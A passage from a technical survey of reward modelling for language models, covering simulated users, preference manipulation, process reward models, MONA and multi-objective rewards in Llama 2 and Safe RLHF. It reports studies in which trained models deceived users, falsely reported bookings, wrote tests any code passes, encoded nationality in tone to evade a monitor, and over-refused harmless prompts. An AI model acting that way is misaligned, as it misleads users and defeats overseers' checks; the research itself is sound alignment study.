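where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. Stopping after 10 steps allows an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps allows 0.05. The bound assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, though forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look.

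The simulated customers may be unrealistic too. To check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and Llama 3.1 agreed with the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a much larger comparison. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were more polite than the people, gave more information upfront and pushed back less on mistakes. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when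 compared with one another.

Better models were not reliably better simulators, and a prompt written to correct the known faults lowered one model's index from 70.9 to 64.6. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also cites a growing body of work in which role-playing models are poor substitutes for people. These results are compatible with the ten-out-of-ten check, because picking the better of two shops is easier than imitating a whole conversation. But they suggest a simulated customer may take bad news more calmly than a person would, in which case simulated hindsight ratings would penalise bad advice too lightly.

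### When the advice changes the person

The definitions in *RLHS* keep the user's preferences fixed. The conversation changes what the customer believes about the TVs, but not the need for 8K. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers preferences that change too. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

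The problem gets harder if the assistant influenced the change. Suppose its training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, but she is content and approves of the assistant. When she first asked for help, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

Carroll and colleagues write the reward as $R_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, so a developer has to decide which $\theta$ to use when evaluating each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this choice.

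| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Manipulation can pay off at once |
| The person at the start | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help anyone develop beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with the AI forbidden to alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
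| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One version that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

In their example for the first row, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, Bob would give the first push a reward of −100. Once it has worked, he gives each further push +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. If only Bob's final judgment counts, the system will convert him even when there is only one step.

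Using Bob's starting preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them keeps him one, and pulls him back if he ever changes his mind. Optimizing for starting preferences can also change people. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into one, and he then hates the life.

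Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem in every case either. A system that plans one step ahead will show clickbait because users lose trust only later. One that plans further ahead can avoid this, but it also has time to make up for the initial loss from changing someone like Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to judging an AI by the preferences a person ends up with, because annotators rate an answer after reading it. Hindsight ratings are open to the same objection, since the AI may have changed the views of the person giving them. Hindsight corrects the rating of a customer who expected 8K resolution and didn't get it, but a user whom a chatbot has converted to a conspiracy theory will probably still rate the chatbot highly a month later.

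The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows every version of the person and how each one arises. Carroll and colleagues point out that even with this knowledge, developers must either accept systems that often do nothing or make value judgments about which kinds of influence are legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the question.

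### Training on the ratings of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested some of these incentives in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In each setting, some or all of the simulated users gave good ratings to answers that were bad for them. The models had ordinary safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well. Within a few rounds of training on these ratings, they learned to deceive users or encourage harmful choices when this earned better ratings.

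When Williams and colleagues reduced the share of exploitable users in the therapy-like setting to 2%, the model still learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treat them badly, while behaving properly with everyone else. A model that can answer different users differently can maximise its reward for each kind separately, so good ratings from the other 98% for honest answers don't discourage it from exploiting the 2%. Paid annotators are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

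Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' test scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the policy stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking.

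Williams and colleagues invented the exploitable users and tested no real ones, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does help show where feedback given in hindsight would work. Later feedback should catch a false report of a booking, because the traveller will lower the rating after arriving without a ticket. It is less likely to catch advice that the user still welcomes afterwards.

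### Waiting for real consequences

A company could avoid simulators by asking real users to rate advice after they know its consequences. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. Of this group, 75% reported following GPT-4o's advice, but it didn't improve their well-being, so the fact that users followed advice is poor evidence that it helped.

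Many other things in a person's life also affect their well-being two weeks later. If one version of a chatbot raised well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another, a trial would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That trial would provide one fairly reliable comparison between two whole models, but a reward model needs thousands of comparisons between individual answers.

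Asking about a specific piece of advice makes it easier to connect the rating with the cause. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built for this purpose. It asks users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, later appears in their Gmail, BITE shows them the conversation and asks for a new rating.

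Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Even if none had really changed, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Most conversations were about homework, and an email is only a rough sign that someone acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes and that BITE's questions may have made people more critical. They didn't train a model on the ratings, and BITE doesn't determine which of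 the two ratings is right.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users who agree would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them.

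Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective, but researchers would have to check that these markers predict real outcomes. The second uses a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out and rewards replies that improve the predicted outcome. The third compares whole conversations after their outcomes are known, for example by how much the users regret what they did. Anderson and colleagues do not report that any of these signals has been used to train a deployed chatbot.

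Under the proposal, users could choose a "coach" that challenges them, but they could overrule it or switch it off at any time, so Alice would get her fast food. Anderson and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid paternalism. The proposal does not settle whether the assistant had helped to change her mind.

Later ratings also miss consequences that the user never learns about. The participant with the outdated policy lowered the rating only because a colleague happened to know it was outdated. Other consequences affect people besides the user. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who read flattering replies were less willing to apologise, and the person owed the apology could not rate the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work in which repeated exposure to such advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. A follow-up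 survey of users could detect that effect, but not the effect on their friends. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add limits on harm to other people to the training objective, and someone other than the user would have to measure that harm.

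## Labelling each step of a mathematical solution

A rating given after the consequences are known can show that a piece of advice failed without showing which sentence was at fault. A single score for a long answer has the same problem. If a language model writes a twenty-line solution to an algebra problem and makes a mistake in the seventh line, the score treats all twenty lines alike. Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame. Outcome supervision judges only the final result and leaves credit assignment to the learning algorithm, while process supervision gives feedback on each step.

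### PRM800K

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two kinds of feedback at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of hard school mathematics problems, with one step per line. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, which might have tied them to one method. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

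Most of those solutions were chosen because their final answers were wrong. The researchers repeatedly retrained their reward model and showed annotators the incorrect solutions that it rated highly. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

Labelling each step also gives more information than a single verdict on the whole solution. Suppose a model always writes ten steps and fails a hard problem 95% of the time. Because failure is expected, the verdict gives only about 0.29 bits on average. If the first mistake is equally likely to fall in any of the ten steps, its position adds about 3.2 bits on average, eleven times as much.

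### From step scores to a solution score

The labels are used to train a process reward model (PRM). After each step, the PRM outputs the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Training maximizes the likelihood of the annotators' labels. Annotators judge each step on its own, so training doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike scores learned from pairwise comparisons, a score of 0.9 is meant to have the same meaning for every problem.

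To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps and $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct. If each $p_i$ is accurate for a step whose predecessors are all correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Some of that difference is fair, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But the PRM may give 0.95 even to a simple step whose real chance of error is below 5%. Splitting a line of algebra in two then lowers the score without changing the mathematics. A four-step solution with three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.5 scores 0.43, higher than the twenty-step solution with every step at 0.95.

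Using the lowest step score instead removes this bias, but then a solution with five doubtful steps scores the same as a solution with one. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' test on 500 problems, where multiplying the step scores picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time and taking the minimum did so 77.6% of the time.

### Comparing step labels with final answers

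The test compared the PRM with an outcome reward model, which learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. Both models chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM did better at every number of solutions, and its lead grew with more solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after training, puts the gain at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, the PRM picked the right answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

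On the easiest problems, the outcome model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it scores too highly. This is a mild case of over-optimisation, and the PRM showed no sign of it.

The two models were trained on different data, however. The outcome model had more than ten times as many solutions, and most of the PRM's solutions were deliberately chosen hard cases. To make a fair comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to label them. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

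The PRM still missed mistakes that looked reasonable. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways to return the same colour. The step did not account for Bob now having two balls of that colour, either of which he could return, so the solution gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

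Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train a policy against the PRM. Their results show that training on step labels produces a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions, but they don't show what happens over a long training run, when a policy could learn to exploit that model's errors.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had compared the same kinds of feedback at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. In one example, the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

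The table shows some of their results for a model with 70 billion parameters. Each method generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one.

| Training of the policy | How it chose a solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
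| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers alone got almost as many answers right as models trained by imitation, and they needed only a few words of human labelling per problem. But their correct answers had many more faulty steps behind them. The last column is noisy because it is based on 200 solutions per model and annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one annotator's mark was enough.

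The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at spotting faulty steps. It agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can help a model get a good result, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

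Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and outcome labels led to similarly accurate final answers, while Lightman and colleagues found a large difference. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale, since the earlier study had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

### Step labels from sampled completions

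Labelling steps by hand requires people who can follow the mathematics. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes expert labels as difficult to scale, and researchers soon looked for ways to do without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. Their program cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and checked the final answers. The step's "soft" label is the share of completions that were right, and its "hard" label is 1 if any were right and 0 otherwise.

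Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Math-Shepherd used its reward model to train policies, with a reward after each step. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

These labels estimate the chance of success from the current position, which reinforcement learning calls the value of a state, rather than whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model finishing the solution still has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is $1-0.9^8\approx57\%$, so the wrong step will probably get a positive label. A correct step in a problem so hard that the model solves it only 10% of the time has a 43% chance of a negative label.

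In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models, trained the same kind of PRM on labels from different sources to measure how much the source matters. They tested whether each PRM could pick a solution with the right answer from eight candidates and find the first wrong step in a solution. The second test, ProcessBench, gives a score out of 100 that is high only if a PRM both finds errors and doesn't flag any in sound solutions.

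| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer picked | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data. But it was worse at picking right answers than the PRM trained on Qwen's completions, and none of the four PRMs beat taking the most common answer (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that policies often write solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, especially on hard problems. The answer-picking test counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM that correctly marks it down loses points. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a public PRM from the Math-Shepherd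 project found the error 14% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 38% of the time.

Developers who tune PRMs on the picking test may therefore end up with outcome models. Four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

When the labels come from completions, each step's score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores is also wrong. If that chance is 0.5 throughout a ten-step solution, multiplying counts the same estimate ten times and gives about 0.001. For these process reward models, using only the last step's score worked better.

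To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the samples where the completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest matched the judge's result on ProcessBench. Their final 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when just asked to find the error, so a strong general model was already better at finding errors than this specially trained PRM.

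More recent methods further reduce the need for step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that is slightly better on average than Qwen's smaller PRM at picking right answers, although Qwen's model was trained with additional large-scale step supervision. Because the comparison measures how well the models pick right answers, it doesn't show which is better at finding faulty steps.

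### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without step scores

R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Several of its developers, including Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had worked on Math-Shepherd. For problems with a definite answer, they trained R1 on the outcome alone and used fixed rules to check it. Their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives these reasons:

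- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- Policies inevitably learn to exploit a learned reward model. Retraining it to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process.

The developers still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers, which fits the 2023 results. They judged the advantage too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale training, but added that their own failures don't prove the approach can't work.

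Outcome rewards can solve the credit-assignment problem if there are enough samples. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, every word of a right answer gets a weight of +1.73 in the update and every word of a wrong one gets −0.58. A faulty step in an answer that happens to be right therefore gets the full +1.73. Over many problems, though, faulty steps appear more often in wrong answers, so the negative weights on them add up.

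R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by this method without first imitating human solutions, solved 77.9% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model with conventional post-training. The method depends on a reliable check. For tasks such as writing, where a learned model had to supply the reward, DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps to avoid exploitation of the reward model.

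### Step scores for agents

By 2026, interest in step rewards had shifted to agents, language models that act in an environment over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes agents that take from 10 to more than 100 turns and read or write hundreds of thousands of tokens. If one wrong action at turn 3 ruins the run, an outcome reward also penalises the dozens of correct actions that follow. Each run takes so much compute that averaging over huge numbers of attempts is less practical than it was for R1. For this reason, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, calls step-level supervision and credit assignment the field's central technical problem.

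Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, added step scores to the outcome reward. A language model judged each step three times, giving +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The reward for step $i$ was

$$R_i = O+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}S_{i,j},$$

where $O$ is +1 if the whole run succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $S_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th judgement of step $i$. A good step in a failed run gets 0 and a bad one gets −2, so the algorithm can tell them apart.

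The judge also kept learning during training, and a program made tasks easier or harder to suit the policy. On types of computer-use task that were absent from training, success rose from 16.1% to 21.3%. On unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it rose from 44.9% to 63.6%. Even after training, only 56.4% of the judge's verdicts on ALFWorld steps were correct. These gains are measured against the untrained policy, so they don't separate the benefit of step scores from that of reinforcement learning in general.

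Researchers disagree about where an agent's step scores should come from. One option is to work backwards from the outcome, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does by re-estimating each step's contribution after the run ends. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the policy's attention, a measure of which earlier text influenced its final response, to decide which steps share the credit. This method improved results on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, with 29.9% fewer interactions.

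The other option is to judge the step directly. *TRCA* (2026) scores steps against a written rubric, and *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model not trained on step labels. The second paper cites evidence that trained PRMs do worse than ordinary prompted language models on material unlike their training data, which is consistent with o1-mini's lead on ProcessBench.

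An agent's steps are harder to judge than the steps of a mathematical solution. A reader can check a line of algebra from the text alone, but the effect of clicking a button depends on the state of the website, which the record of the run may not include. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and rewards is sometimes not enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. In those cases, a step score is a guess unless someone restores the website to its earlier state and tries a different action.

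### A short horizon as a safeguard

Uesato and colleagues also saw a safety benefit in step feedback. An assistant rewarded for overall satisfaction may make its users easier to please, as in the examples of Carroll and colleagues. If users instead rate each action separately, an action can still change their preferences, but its reward doesn't include the better ratings that later actions receive as a result, so training doesn't favour causing such changes. Uesato and colleagues trained their own step-feedback policy this way, treating each step as a separate episode.

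Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its own reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, so the value of action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ becomes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

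where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the estimate without seeing what actually happens next. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward by following a plan that its developers wouldn't want and that no single step could achieve. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings.

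In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

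In the loan setting, the model rewrote a loan application as a summary to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the new summary treated the same finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

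The remaining setting was a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The agent loses 0.01 points per move, so one that plans far ahead gains from blocking the camera if this takes fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent that counts only the next move gains nothing from blocking the camera, and the overseer's approval doesn't reward it either.

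Step rewards alone did not prevent the hacking. In the two language-model settings, both methods got the same rewards at each step, including the judgement of the tests and the monitor's penalty. But ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence the first step.

The method also fails when approval depends on real outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the decision-making model acted on each summary, and the quality of its decision served as the summary's approval. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

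This is hard to reconcile with the simulated hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is safer for future systems that people can't fully evaluate, because a policy that learns from outcomes can find ways to produce good-looking ones. But foresight ratings rewarded the chatbot for claiming that a cheap TV had 8K resolution. MONA doesn't address single-step hacks, such as making a false claim or writing code that simply outputs the expected result for each test. Farquhar and colleagues would combine MONA with better methods of checking individual steps.

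They acknowledge that a policy trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is the 37th move of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. They proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks might go unnoticed, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and fix. Developers can also compromise by counting rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid, a longer horizon made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera.

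The evidence comes from three settings that the researchers designed to produce the problem, two of them only two steps long. It supports the logic of the method but gives little indication of how much ability a policy would lose over a hundred-step task, where the overseer has to forecast much more.

### Effects on the four assumptions

Process supervision partly relaxes the single-score assumption by giving each answer many scores. But these scores all measure correctness, and they are combined into one number to rank solutions. Scoring separate criteria or passages of text is another way to relax the assumption. Process supervision still relies on the independence assumption, but this does less harm in mathematics, where annotators are checking a fact more than reporting a preference.

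Step labels remove the no-dynamics assumption within a solution, because annotators judge each step in light of the earlier ones. But the assumption remains for the user and the world, because nothing outside the text responds to a step. The agents of 2026 change their surroundings, but those changes come from the environment, and the step scores only help to interpret them.

Step labelling also keeps the short-horizon assumption, because annotators judge each step as soon as they read it. This is reasonable for a line of algebra, since later steps can't make it wrong. Labels from completions avoid the assumption because they depend on the final answer, but this makes them worse for finding mistakes. MONA is designed to keep the assumption. It uses an overseer's possibly mistaken forecast so that the policy isn't rewarded for manipulating what comes later.

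## Llama 2's two reward models and later rewards with several parts

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of Llama 2, with separate reward models for two conflicting criteria, helpfulness and safety (*Llama 2*, 2023).

### Choosing between two scores

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded how much better the preferred one was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For the safety comparisons, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers.

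According to the paper, a single reward model would have to learn both which answer is better and whether the prompt is an attempt to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows how often each of the two models agreed with annotators.

| Comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 80.7% | 64.6% |
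| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 89.9% | 94.3% |

The safety model judged helpfulness poorly, but the helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model did, probably because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons.

During reinforcement learning, a fixed rule decided which score counted. With $R_h$ for the helpfulness score and $R_s$ for the safety score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score was

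$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag, or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted the usual penalty for drift. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The risk tags were meant to cover prompts likely to produce more unsafe answers.

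Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. It earns 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. On a tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, so a flat refusal with a safety score of 0.95 beats a careful, useful answer with a safety score of 0.90. The safety score may still include some credit for helpfulness, because Meta's guidelines asked annotators to favour safe answers that also gave useful information.

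To study the tension between helpfulness and safety, Meta trained six versions of the model with the same 0.9 million helpfulness examples and between 0 and about 0.1 million safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score a lot and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, but the models also refused more harmless requests. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about one in 2,000 ordinary prompts, too few to change the average helpfulness score. It wrongly refused much more often on 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

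### Compromises that a weighted sum can't select

The simplest way to combine scores is to take a weighted sum. Suppose three policies handle risky requests differently and score between 0 and 1 on helpfulness and safety.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight average | Lower score of a typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
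| Gives partial help | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Complies or refuses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, complying earns $w$, refusing earns $1-w$, and partial help earns 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so partial help never earns the most. With equal weights, a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives all three kinds of answer equally often, the best policy complies 42% of the time, refuses 42% and gives partial help 16%.

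A policy that alternates between complying and refusing averages 0.5 on both criteria, which looks better than partial help, even though each answer completely fails one criterion. A developer who prefers partial help has to combine the two scores for each answer before averaging, for example by taking the lower one. Rules that use only a policy's average scores give the same result for the alternating policy as for one whose every answer scores 0.5 on both criteria.

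### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set a limit on harm and made answers as helpful as possible within it. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

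The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A limit on the cost needs a fixed zero, which comparisons can't provide. An extra term in the loss used the safe and unsafe labels to set one, pushing the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

The researchers first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

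$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In training, the policy maximises $R-\lambda C$. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. For example, suppose a detailed but harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5 the harmful answer scores 1.5 and the refusal 0.5. At λ = 2 they score 0 and 2.

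Dai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of the model's answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, and annotators also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

They also trained policies with seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one criterion but worsened the other, and even the moderate values, 1 and 2, gave worse results than the moving multiplier. In an idealised version of this problem, some fixed λ leads to the same best policy as the limit. The practical advantage of the moving multiplier is probably that developers don't have to guess that value in advance.

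A limit on the average still allows some very harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero. In the table above, a policy that complies 60% of the time and refuses 40% has an average safety score of 0.4, the same as partial help, and is more helpful on average. Maximising helpfulness under a limit on average safety would therefore favour this policy over partial help.

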